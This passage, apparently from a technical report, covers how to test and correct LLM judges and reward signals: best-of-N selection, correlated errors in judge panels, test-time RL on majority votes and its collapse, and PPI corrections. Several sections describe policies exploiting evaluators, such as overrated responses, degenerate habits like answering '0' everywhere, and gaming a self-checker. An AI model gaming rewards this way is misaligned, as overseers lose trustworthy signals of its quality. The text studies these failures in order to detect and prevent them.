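Selection also lets developers find rare errors with far fewer expert labels. If all 200 of the best-of-1,000 responses are correct, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate at N = 1,000 is below 1.5%. If overrated responses are equally common on every prompt, they must make up fewer than about 1 in 67,000 of the policy's responses. Reaching the same conclusion from randomly chosen responses would take about 200,000 expert labels.

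For reinforcement learning, the developer can save the policy at several points in training and have experts label fresh responses from each version. The results may stay flat because low reward variance left the policy almost unchanged, in which case the evaluator hasn't been seriously tested. Plotting the results against both the evaluator's average score and the KL divergence from the initial policy would reveal this.

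A good best-of-N result isn't enough to clear an evaluator for reinforcement learning, because training can lead the policy to responses that would almost never appear in 1,000 samples from the starting version. Testing somewhat beyond the intended strength of optimisation is also worthwhile. If performance collapses soon after the planned stopping point, a small change in the policy or the prompts might cause problems.

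If the developer adds the newly labelled failures to the evaluator's training data, the retrained evaluator may overrate different responses, so it needs another test on a newly selected set.

### When the policy is a newer model

An evaluator that passes these tests may do worse when a newer model becomes the policy. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by training judges on responses from older, weaker models and testing them on responses from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so judges couldn't succeed just by recognising the better model.

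The experiments used three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and three training methods. The table gives the range of results across all nine combinations on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on older models' responses: newer models' responses against older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 points |
| Newer models' responses: judge trained on newer responses against judge trained on older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 points |
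| Older models' responses: judge trained on newer responses against judge trained on older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 points |
| New questions against questions seen in training, with new responses to both | −10.2 to +0.6 points |

Unfamiliarity explains the drop on newer models' responses better than the idea that these responses are harder to judge. In eight of the nine combinations, judges trained on newer responses were more accurate on newer responses than on older ones.

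The drop on new questions was often larger, so a test for a new policy should hold out whole questions too.

Singh and colleagues tested small fine-tuned judges, and their newest source model dates from March 2025. The performance of larger judges that are prompted rather than fine-tuned may change differently over time. The responses were ordinary samples, so the study doesn't show what happens when a newer model's responses are selected for high scores. A stronger policy might write fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones could be more convincing.

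When the model changes, the developer should repeat the test with new expert labels on the new model's selected responses. It also helps to have experts label some of its unselected responses. If the judge is less accurate on those than it was on the old model's, it needs retraining even before selection lowers its accuracy further. If its accuracy on unselected responses holds steady but the share of selected responses that are correct falls as N grows, the developer should select less aggressively or train the judge on the mistakes that selection has exposed.

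## When agreement stands in for expert labels

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often rely on agreement instead. If several judges choose the same response, or a model repeatedly reaches the same answer to a maths problem, developers treat that result as correct. Repeated votes from one judge can only converge on the verdict it gives most often. Agreement between different judges can be better evidence, but only if they seldom make the same mistakes.

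### Panels of judges

Suppose nine judges give yes-or-no verdicts and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge, if they all make the same errors.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose every judge gets the same 10% of items wrong, and on the rest each judge is right eight times out of nine, independently of the others. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall.

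| Panel of nine | Majority right | Verdicts that are unanimous | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 98.0% | 13% | Almost none |
| 10% of items fool everyone | 89.9% | 41% | 24% |
| Every error shared | 80.0% | 100% | 20% |

The middle panel's accuracy can't rise above 90%, however many judges join it. Its unanimous verdicts are less reliable than a single judge's, because so many of them come from items that every judge gets wrong. When its judges disagree, the panel's verdict is right 99.8% of the time. Real items don't divide this neatly, but unanimity is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

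A developer can't detect the problem from a high rate of unanimity either, because a panel would also agree often if the items were easy. With gold labels, the developer can count how often two judges are both wrong. This happens on 4% of items for judges with independent errors and on 11% for two judges from the middle panel, or about 16 and 44 items out of 400.

### How often models make the same mistake

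*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Sharing a developer or an architecture made models' errors more alike, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

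Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that LLM judges favour models similar to themselves. Both studies predate the current generation of models, so the exact figures have probably changed. But a panel of the best model from each company may be less diverse than it seems.

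Agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness when fewer wrong answers are possible. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time and err independently, so both are right on 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, they agree on a wrong answer on 1.6% of questions, and an answer they share is right 96% of the time. If their wrong answers coincide 60% of the time, as on Kim and colleagues' leaderboard, a shared answer is right 79% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so a shared answer is right 69% of the time. Agreement on the answer to a sum is therefore much better evidence of correctness than agreement that an essay is good.

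### Ensembles of reward models

Some developers train several reward models and average their scores or take the lowest, to stop a policy from exploiting one model's mistakes. The reward model in the earlier best-of-N example overrated 1 response in 1,000. If three reward models each did so independently, all three would overrate only 1 response in a billion, and taking the lowest score would almost eliminate the problem. Taking the lowest score would not help if all three overrated the same responses.

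*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports a result between these extremes. Ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members started from separate pretraining runs (the stage in which a language model learns from general text) than when they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. The experiments are old, but if most labellers share a mistake, every reward model that learns from their labels is still likely to share it too.

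### How a model trains on its own majority answer

A policy's agreement with itself can also stand in for expert labels. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers an unlabelled question many times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Responses that give this answer earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The pseudo-label replaces an evaluator's judgement, but it comes from the policy being trained, so it changes as the policy changes.

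He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as those from checkable answers.) By the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength *λ*, a full update changes the leading answer's share of responses from *p* to

*p*′ = *p*e^(1/*λ*)/(*p*e^(1/*λ*) + 1 − *p*).

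This multiplies the odds of the leading answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), by e^(1/*λ*). If each update starts from the previous update's policy and the leading answer stays the same, *k* updates multiply the odds by e^(*k*/*λ*), so the leading answer's share tends to 1 as *k* grows.

The formula does not depend on whether the leading answer is correct. Suppose *λ* is 1 and a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and other answers 25% of the time.

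| Full updates | Wrong answer's share (average reward) | Right answer's share (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 20.7% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.6% |

If the leading answer were the right one, the reward column would be exactly the same, and accuracy would rise from 40% to 99%.

Real training moves only part of the way at each step. He et al. prove that the leading answer's share still tends to 1 if every step makes at least some minimum progress and the leading answer never changes. They checked this on four maths problems, with 1,024 responses per step. The leading answers started with shares of 7% to 15%, kept their lead throughout, and all reached at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

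The assumption is less reliable with eight responses per problem, the number He and colleagues normally used. In the example above, the right answer would get more votes than the wrong one in about 36% of groups of eight.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues used majority voting to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 maths problems. On three sets of competition problems, it at first matched or beat the same model trained with gold labels, but then its accuracy fell. Its average reward kept rising while reward accuracy, which measures how well the pseudo-rewards match the gold rewards, declined. The most stable settings they found delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

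Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence also led to a rise and fall, although the symptoms differed. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty about the next token produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. The fall came latest with majority voting and with self-certainty, a measure that compares the model's predictions with random guessing.

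The update formula explains only part of this. If the leading answer were right on 60% of problems and training only reinforced it, accuracy would settle at about 60%. But in another test, the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero within 200 steps, so correct majorities must have been destroyed too. This is probably because the policy uses the same weights for every problem, so it can drift towards a habit that wins votes across problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest example, answering "0" to every problem.

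Collapse also depends heavily on the starting model. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout, while the base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40. He et al. therefore propose using the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from training on gold labels. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains. The measure needs gold labels as they define it, because reward accuracy compares the pseudo-rewards with gold ones, although they say it needs none.

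### Small datasets and self-verification

Whether the model collapsed depended on the size of the dataset. He and colleagues trained the same small model for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems, and it collapsed with 512 or more but not with 32 or 128. They suggest that memorizing a few problems barely affects the rest of the model. The policy trained on 32 problems had moved only 0.057 from its starting point in KL divergence, about half as far as the one trained on 512.

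Pseudo-labels can be wrong even when training doesn't collapse. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the majority vote was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet the model's accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved. A developer who saw the benchmark scores rise might easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was learning correct answers to the 32 problems and that the votes could be used as labels.

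He and colleagues also tried a reward based on checking. They used the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with a line of arithmetic. The model wrote a solution and then, under a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. Reward accuracy fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the checker, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5. The true success rate kept rising throughout. An instruction-tuned version improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

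He et al. class this as an external reward, but the same model wrote and checked the solutions. A calculator or a compiler is external because it stays equally reliable whatever the policy learns. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. The result shows that a model can supervise itself on a task where checking is much easier than solving, but judging a research report may not be much easier than writing one.

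### Why many wrong labels can cancel out

Majority voting's early success still needs explaining, given how many of its labels are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that developers should look at the whole batch of problems instead of one problem at a time. Every problem in a batch contributes to a single update of shared weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, each problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A single wrong label therefore does little damage, and the harm depends on whether many wrong labels push the update in the same direction.

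Suppose each of 256 problems contributes an update of length 1, with a component of 0.15 in a direction common to all of them. Wilson and colleagues measured roughly this value on problems with a correct majority. The common components add up to 38. Suppose also that 77 of the labels are wrong and each adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, leaving a total length of about √77, or 9. If they all point the same way, their total length is 77, twice the size of the useful signal.

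To see which case applies, Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the updates from majority voting and those from gold labels. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correction for sampling noise, the estimated cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. (An estimate can exceed 1, although the true cosine can't.) In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. They estimated that the majority-vote update would still make the right answer to these problems more likely 82% of the time.

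They also reversed some of the gold labels, either at random or by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the cosine similarity with the update from the true gold labels.

| Labels reversed (approximate) | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

An evaluator that is wrong 30% of the time can still train a model well if its errors are unrelated, but it can do active harm if they follow a rule. A known bias, such as a preference for long answers, is therefore a concern. An off-the-shelf reward model did better than this might suggest, with a cosine of 0.982, though it was measurably worse than majority voting on the same responses.

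The comparison leaves out 92 of the 256 problems in the main model's batch, those on which gold labels gave every response the same reward. Majority voting changes nothing when all the responses to a problem are right, because they agree, but when all are wrong it can reinforce the most common wrong answer. Any effect it had on the excluded problems was therefore to reinforce a wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues had little choice, since these problems produce no gold update to compare with, but the near-perfect cosines describe only problems that the model gets right some of the time.

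Gold labels also produced a better model. After 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of a single response on the 500 maths problems in MATH-500 rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote labels and 26.2 with gold labels. The accuracy of a 64-response majority vote rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote labels, but to 84.5% with gold labels. Training on majority-vote labels mainly taught the model to give in one try the answer it would have reached by voting. It also corrected some wrong majorities, including 13 of the 66 on the hardest problems, which were not used for training.

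### Which answer locks in

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) study what happens to a single question when training continues until one answer has at least 95% of the probability, which they call locking in. Locking in appears to be permanent, since none of the 1,792 locked-in answers lost its place in the runs they continued for 300 steps.

If two answers start close together, chance decides which one locks in. A few lucky votes can put the runner-up ahead, and from then on the reward widens its lead. In the simplest version of the model, where training can adjust each answer separately, the runner-up wins with a probability of about

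1 − Φ(gap/(*σ*√*η*)).

Here the gap is the difference between the two answers' starting log-probabilities, *η* is the size of a training step, *σ* measures the noise in the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap equals *σ*√*η*, the runner-up wins 16% of the time. Halving the step size lowers this to 8%. Smaller steps therefore make the answer that starts ahead more likely to win, even if it is wrong.

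In a real network, changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of the others, which can favour one of the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to simulate each run. They tested the resulting forecasts on ten-option multiple-choice questions, using three models with up to 7 billion parameters. The forecasts had a smaller mean squared error than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes, although the forecast probabilities were not always well calibrated.

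The forecasts predict which answer will win but don't measure whether it is right. For one model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. A developer could use the forecasts to find questions whose winner is still uncertain and reserve expert labels for those, but this would miss questions where a wrong answer has a large lead.

### Whether these results conflict

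Wilson and colleagues find that majority voting moves the weights in nearly the right direction, while Hwang and colleagues find that it can make a wrong answer permanent. The two results are compatible. Wilson and colleagues measured average updates over large batches of varied problems, in runs of about 20 steps. Hwang and colleagues trained repeatedly on one to 64 questions until the answers stopped changing. When a question repeats, a wrong label can push the weights in the same direction many times, and Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to do worse when problems recur.

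Sharing weights across questions affects the outcome in both studies. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the answer that initially led won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained on the questions separately. Training on other questions can therefore overturn an early lead, but this helps only if it moves the model towards correct answers.

Wilson and colleagues' explanation is harder to reconcile with the collapses that He and colleagues saw. He and colleagues' run on 16,384 problems used 32 problems per step for 600 steps, so it went through the data only about 1.2 times, too few for repetition to be the main reason it collapsed. Errors that are almost unrelated at first may gradually line up. Wilson and colleagues found that errors accumulated over nine steps slightly faster than unrelated ones would, but they didn't analyse what happened after step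 20. The smaller batches in He and colleagues' run may also have given errors less opportunity to cancel. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation over a full run, from early gains to collapse.

### Agreement within the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's own signals can be better evidence of truth if they cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. At each step of a solution, they measure which candidate answer the model rates most likely. In correct solutions, the final answer tended to become the most likely one early and remain so, while in incorrect solutions the most likely answer kept changing for longer. Their method, CoVo, rewards groups of solutions that settle on an answer early and adds a bonus for exploring unlikely steps.

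CoVo's results are encouraging. Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2% on a set of maths problems after training with CoVo, against 51.8% after training on gold labels with a standard method. Qwen2.5 3B reached 68.2%, above two of the methods that used gold labels. He et al. claim that all such rewards eventually fail, but they did not test CoVo.

Still, an early and steady answer is evidence of confidence, which may be misplaced. A model that has learned a false formula will probably reach the wrong answer early and stay with it. Zhang and colleagues' finding holds on average, and training a policy on the signal rewards it for committing early whether or not it is right.

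### Adding evidence from tools

A more direct remedy is to check the answers before counting the votes. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a second language model turn each solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution gets extra votes, usually five instead of one.

Suppose 30 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 20 give the right one, and the rest are scattered among other answers. If each response gets one vote, the wrong answer wins. Now suppose a response that passes the check gets five votes instead, and 12 of the right responses and 2 of the wrong ones pass. The right answer then wins with 8 + 12 × 5 = 68 votes to 28 + 2 × 5 = 38.

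This method beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark that Liao and colleagues tried, though often by only one to three percentage points. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, or by one or two of the 30 problems. About half of that gain came from having the second model check the solutions without running code.

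The verifier was right about only 73% of that model's solutions, and giving verified responses more votes worked better than ignoring all unverified ones. The program also follows the reasoning it is meant to check, so if a solution misreads the question and then calculates correctly, the program may well confirm the wrong answer.

Tools helped most when they could determine the answer. Liao and colleagues used puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies. Majority voting lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, but translating the puzzles into logic and running a solver raised it to 78.5%. If the translation is right, the solver's answer is close to a gold label. But when the policy called the tools itself, voting on the results did worse than ordinary majority voting, apparently because mistakes in using the tools affected the votes.

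### Abstaining when the vote is close

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, add no outside information but don't trust the most common answer as a pseudo-label when few responses agree on it. Such weak agreement is especially dangerous in GRPO, a common training method that rescales rewards within each group of responses. If a share *f* of the responses matches the pseudo-label, each matching response gets a rescaled reward of √((1 − *f*)/*f*). This is 3 when 10% of responses match, 1 when half do, and 0.33 when 90% do, so each matching response is reinforced more strongly when fewer match.

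Yan and colleagues accept a pseudo-label only if the leading answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the earlier example, where the wrong answer led by 40% to 35%, the method would accept no pseudo-label. It can still mark answers as wrong if they have less than 12.5% of the votes and the model was unusually uncertain while writing them. The uncertainty condition is meant to protect rare correct answers.

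The table compares this method with plain majority voting when each problem had 32 candidate responses.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B, majority voting | Qwen2.5-3B, with abstention | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority voting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 2.6% | 8.4% | 16.8% | 26.9% |
| AMC | 39.4% | 41.5% | 65.7% | 66.9% |
| MATH-500 | 66.9% | 68.2% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
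| Minerva | 31.6% | 29.5% | 14.5% | 41.6% |
| GPQA | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% | 25.4% |

The average gain for the 7B model is 7.7 points, but most of that comes from Minerva, where majority voting collapsed during training. Without Minerva, the average gain is 2.8 points. The 3B model did worse on Minerva with abstention, and again with 64 candidates. Abstention seems most useful for hard problems and for preventing collapse.

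Abstention can't help with confident mistakes. A wrong answer with 60% of the votes passes both thresholds, as does an error that every panel member shares. Abstention and tools therefore deal with different problems, and a developer could reasonably use both.

### Testing agreement with withheld answers

Agreement is evidence of truth when judges or samples are more likely to reach the right answer than any particular wrong one, and rarely make the same errors. A developer cannot confirm either condition from the votes alone, but can test both by withholding some gold answers from the system during training and voting, then comparing its verdicts with them.

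The most informative items for experts to label are those on which the whole panel of judges agrees, so experts should label a random sample of these rather than only the disputed items. In the example where all the judges got the same 10% of items wrong, a sample of 50 unanimous verdicts would contain about 12 mistakes. If the judges' errors were independent, it would almost certainly contain none.

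To check a policy that trains on its own votes, the developer could take 800 problems with gold answers, put half into the training set without their answers and keep the other half out. The first half shows how many pseudo-labels are right, and the second shows whether the model is improving on problems it hasn't practised. The test by He and colleagues with 32 wrong majorities shows that these two measures can move in opposite directions.

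The developer should also measure how often answers are right at each level of agreement, and repeat the measurement throughout training. Suppose answers with at least 90% of the votes are right 95% of the time at the start. After training, many wrong answers may have passed 90% too, as the wrong answer in the earlier table did after three updates. A 90% threshold that was safe at the start can then accept most of the errors.

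With 400 problems in each half, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the developer can detect a large drop but not a small one. If the average reward rises while accuracy on the withheld answers falls, the developer should stop and return to an earlier version of the policy.

The withheld problems also need to resemble the ones without known answers. Problems with known answers are often easier, and the model may have seen some of them before, so agreement may be a better sign of truth on them than on the others.

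## Using a few gold labels to correct a biased evaluator

A judge that passes too many bad responses can still help measure how good a model is. With a few hundred gold labels, a developer can estimate how far the judge's average score is from the true average and subtract the difference. As the developer adds gold labels and judged responses, the corrected average converges on the true one, unless the gold labels share an error, in which case it converges on the average they imply. The correction doesn't fix the judge's mistakes about individual responses, so it helps with reporting a benchmark score or comparing models but not with best-of-N selection or training, which use each response's score.

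An uncorrected average can even rank a better model below a worse one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes-or-no questions when the judge's answers are the answer key and every model is right wherever the judge is right. If the judge is right on 80% of questions, a model that is right on 85% matches the key on 95%, because it and the judge are both right on 80% and both wrong on 15%. A model that is right on 90% matches the key on only 90%, so the better model gets the lower score.

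### Correcting with error rates

Let *θ* be the share of responses that are truly acceptable, *a* the judge's false-accept rate and *r* its false-reject rate. The judge passes a share 1 − *r* of the acceptable responses and a share *a* of the others, so its overall pass rate is

*p* = *θ*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *θ*)*a*.

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* − *a*)/(1 − *r* − *a*).

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for LLM judges.

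Zhu's judge had a false-accept rate of 10.4% and a false-reject rate of 0.1%. If it credits 60% of the lines on a set of checklists, the corrected share of satisfied lines is (0.60 − 0.104)/(0.999 − 0.104), or about 55%. Out of 1,000 lines, the responses actually satisfy about 554, and the judge credits nearly all of these plus 46 of the other 446. About 1 in 13 of its credits is wrong, and the correction does not identify which ones.

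The corrected share is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. Zhu's 95% interval for the false-accept rate ran from 5.5% to 15.5%, which would put the corrected share anywhere from 58% down to 53%. Narrowing this range requires collecting more gold labels, not judging more responses.

The denominator, 1 − *r* − *a*, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad responses equally often. Because the formula divides by J, any error in the numerator doubles if J is 0.5 and grows tenfold if J is 0.1.

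Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that accepts 30% of wrong responses (*a*) and rejects 10% of correct ones (*r*). This judge's raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. With 1,000 judged responses and 200 gold labels, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while intervals around the corrected score did about 95% of the time. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of the bias in six models' win rates, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

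Part of the remedy is choosing how to split the gold labels between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Lee and colleagues show that, when both error rates are small, the best ratio of unacceptable to acceptable responses is about (1/*p* − 1)√(*a*/*r*). For Zhu's judge this is 6.8, so about 174 of 200 labels should go to statements that are absent. The developer doesn't know which statements are absent before labelling, but could construct some or use an older labelled set. Picking them by the judge's verdict would distort the error rates, because a sample of responses the judge rejected contains no false accepts.

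The correction assumes that the error rates carry over to the new responses. Suppose a new model's mistakes are more convincing, so the false-accept rate rises from 10.4% to 25%, and half of its responses are acceptable. The judge passes 62.5% of them, and correcting with the old rates gives 58% instead of 50%. More gold labels from the old model would make this estimate more precise but leave it near 58%. In general, the error is (1 − *θ*) times the change in the false-accept rate, divided by J. For a judge with a J of 0.3, the same change would produce an error of 24 points.

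### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average score without estimating the judge's error rates. The developer averages the judge's scores on many unlabelled responses, then adds the average of gold label minus judge score on a labelled sample.

Suppose experts label 400 randomly chosen responses, with these results:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
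|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 230 | 50 |
| Judge rejects | 18 | 102 |

The judge passes 70% of this sample and the experts pass 62%, so the average difference is −8 points. If the judge passes 72% of another 10,000 responses, the PPI estimate is 72% − 8% = 64%. The experts' labels alone would give 62%. The PPI estimate is higher because the judge passes a smaller share of the labelled sample than of the other responses, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly worse.

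The labelled sample has to be random because its average difference between the judge's scores and the gold labels is used to estimate the average difference across all responses. Suppose the judge scores 20 points too high on the fifth of responses it is least sure about and 5 points too high on the rest, which averages to 8 points. A developer who labelled only the uncertain fifth would subtract 20 points from the judge's 72% instead of 8, and as labels accumulated the estimate would converge on 52% rather than the correct 64%.

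The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance of the judge's verdicts/*N* + variance of the differences/*n*,

where *N* is the number of unlabelled responses and *n* the number of gold labels. In the example, the 95% interval is 4.1 points either way, compared with 4.8 for the gold labels alone. Nearly all of that comes from the second part, so judging a million more responses would barely help.

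The number of gold labels needed depends on how much the differences between the judge's scores and the gold labels vary, rather than how large they are. If the harshest judge of the Brazilian essays had scored every essay exactly 189 points too low, one gold label would have been enough to correct its average. A judge that has no overall bias but errs unpredictably in both directions needs far more gold labels.

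If the differences vary too much, plain PPI can do worse than ignoring the judge. The usual remedy is to apply only part of the adjustment:

estimate = gold average + *λ* × (judge's average on unlabelled responses − judge's average on labelled ones).

Setting *λ* = 1 gives plain PPI, and setting *λ* = 0 removes the judge's scores from the estimate. In the example, the best *λ* is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 63.3%, plus or minus 3.7 points. With the best *λ*, the variance is never higher than with gold labels alone.

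The error-rate correction can do worse than a plain human evaluation that uses the same labels. Lee and colleagues show that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to do better. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

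### Which correction survives a change of model

The two methods fail under different conditions. Suppose the labelled responses come from a model that is right 25% of the time. The judge with *a* = 30% and *r* = 10% passes 45% of them, which is 20 points too many. If a new model is right 50% of the time, the same judge passes 60% of its responses, which is 10 points too many. Subtracting the old 20-point difference gives 40%, while correcting with the old error rates gives the true 50%. PPI therefore needs gold labels for responses from the model under test. Error rates can be reused, but only if *a* and *r* are the same for both models' responses.

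A judge's accuracy on one model's responses often doesn't carry over to another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* reports that one harmful-content judge's accuracy on responses to direct requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested how this affects comparisons. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose answer key supplied the gold labels. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

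| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Weighted PPI, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, sharing the error rates made an already wrong estimate much worse, and its interval excluded the true difference. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI did get the direction of the difference right, but its interval also excluded the true value.

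Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and sharing error rates only if the values are similar. The mathematics results show that this check is necessary but not sufficient. The values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still showed Qwen clearly ahead when the models were practically tied. The check also requires gold labels for both models, so sharing saves less labelling. Once a developer has those labels, running PPI on each model would usually be better.

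### Why a weaker judge can at most halve the labelling

How much PPI reduces the need for gold labels depends on the correlation, *ρ*, between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. With unlimited judged responses and the best *λ*, an estimate from *n* gold labels is as precise as one from *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) gold labels used alone. In the example with 400 labels, *ρ*² is 0.40, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 670 gold labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if it has only yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample of gold labels.

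They also prove that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least 50% of the time but no more often than the evaluated model is correct. In that case, no such method can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half, however many responses the judge scores.

To see why, suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with the gold labels at most 90% of the time. A judge that passed everything would agree 90% of the time. Compared with that baseline, each wrong answer the real judge rejects raises its agreement, and each right answer it rejects lowers its agreement by the same amount. Since its agreement is no higher than the baseline, at least half of its rejections must be mistakes.

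At best, the evaluator rejects all of the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and right answers that make up another 10% of the total. Then *ρ*² is (0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2)²/(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.44, and each gold label is worth 1.8. For other accuracies, the same calculation gives a maximum of twice the model's accuracy, which approaches 2 as that accuracy approaches 100%.

High agreement with the gold labels doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of them needed. If 90% of this model's responses are correct and a judge passes a random 90% of them, it agrees with the gold labels 82% of the time and has no overall bias. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so they don't make the estimate any more precise than the gold labels alone would.

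In practice the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found that a gold label combined with the judge's verdicts was worth less than two without them, often much less, except when the strongest models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts brought the figure close to two for some models but never above it. Earlier applications of PPI that they cite rarely gained more than 50%. These judges are old, but the theorem applies to any judge that is no better than the model under test, which is the normal situation when that model is a new frontier model.

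Each gold label is worth somewhat more if the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict, sometimes enough to pass the limit of two. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, each label was worth slightly more than two for evaluating a model 5% less accurate than Llama itself, but less than two for the stronger Claude 3.5. The gain can be larger if judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, each label could be worth up to eight. Checking a proof against a reference solution might be easy enough for this, but grading a research report on an unfamiliar subject probably isn't.

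### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

With very few gold labels, estimated error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts them to a plausible range. Under that restriction, it looks for the combination of failure rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate that makes all the gold labels and verdicts most likely.

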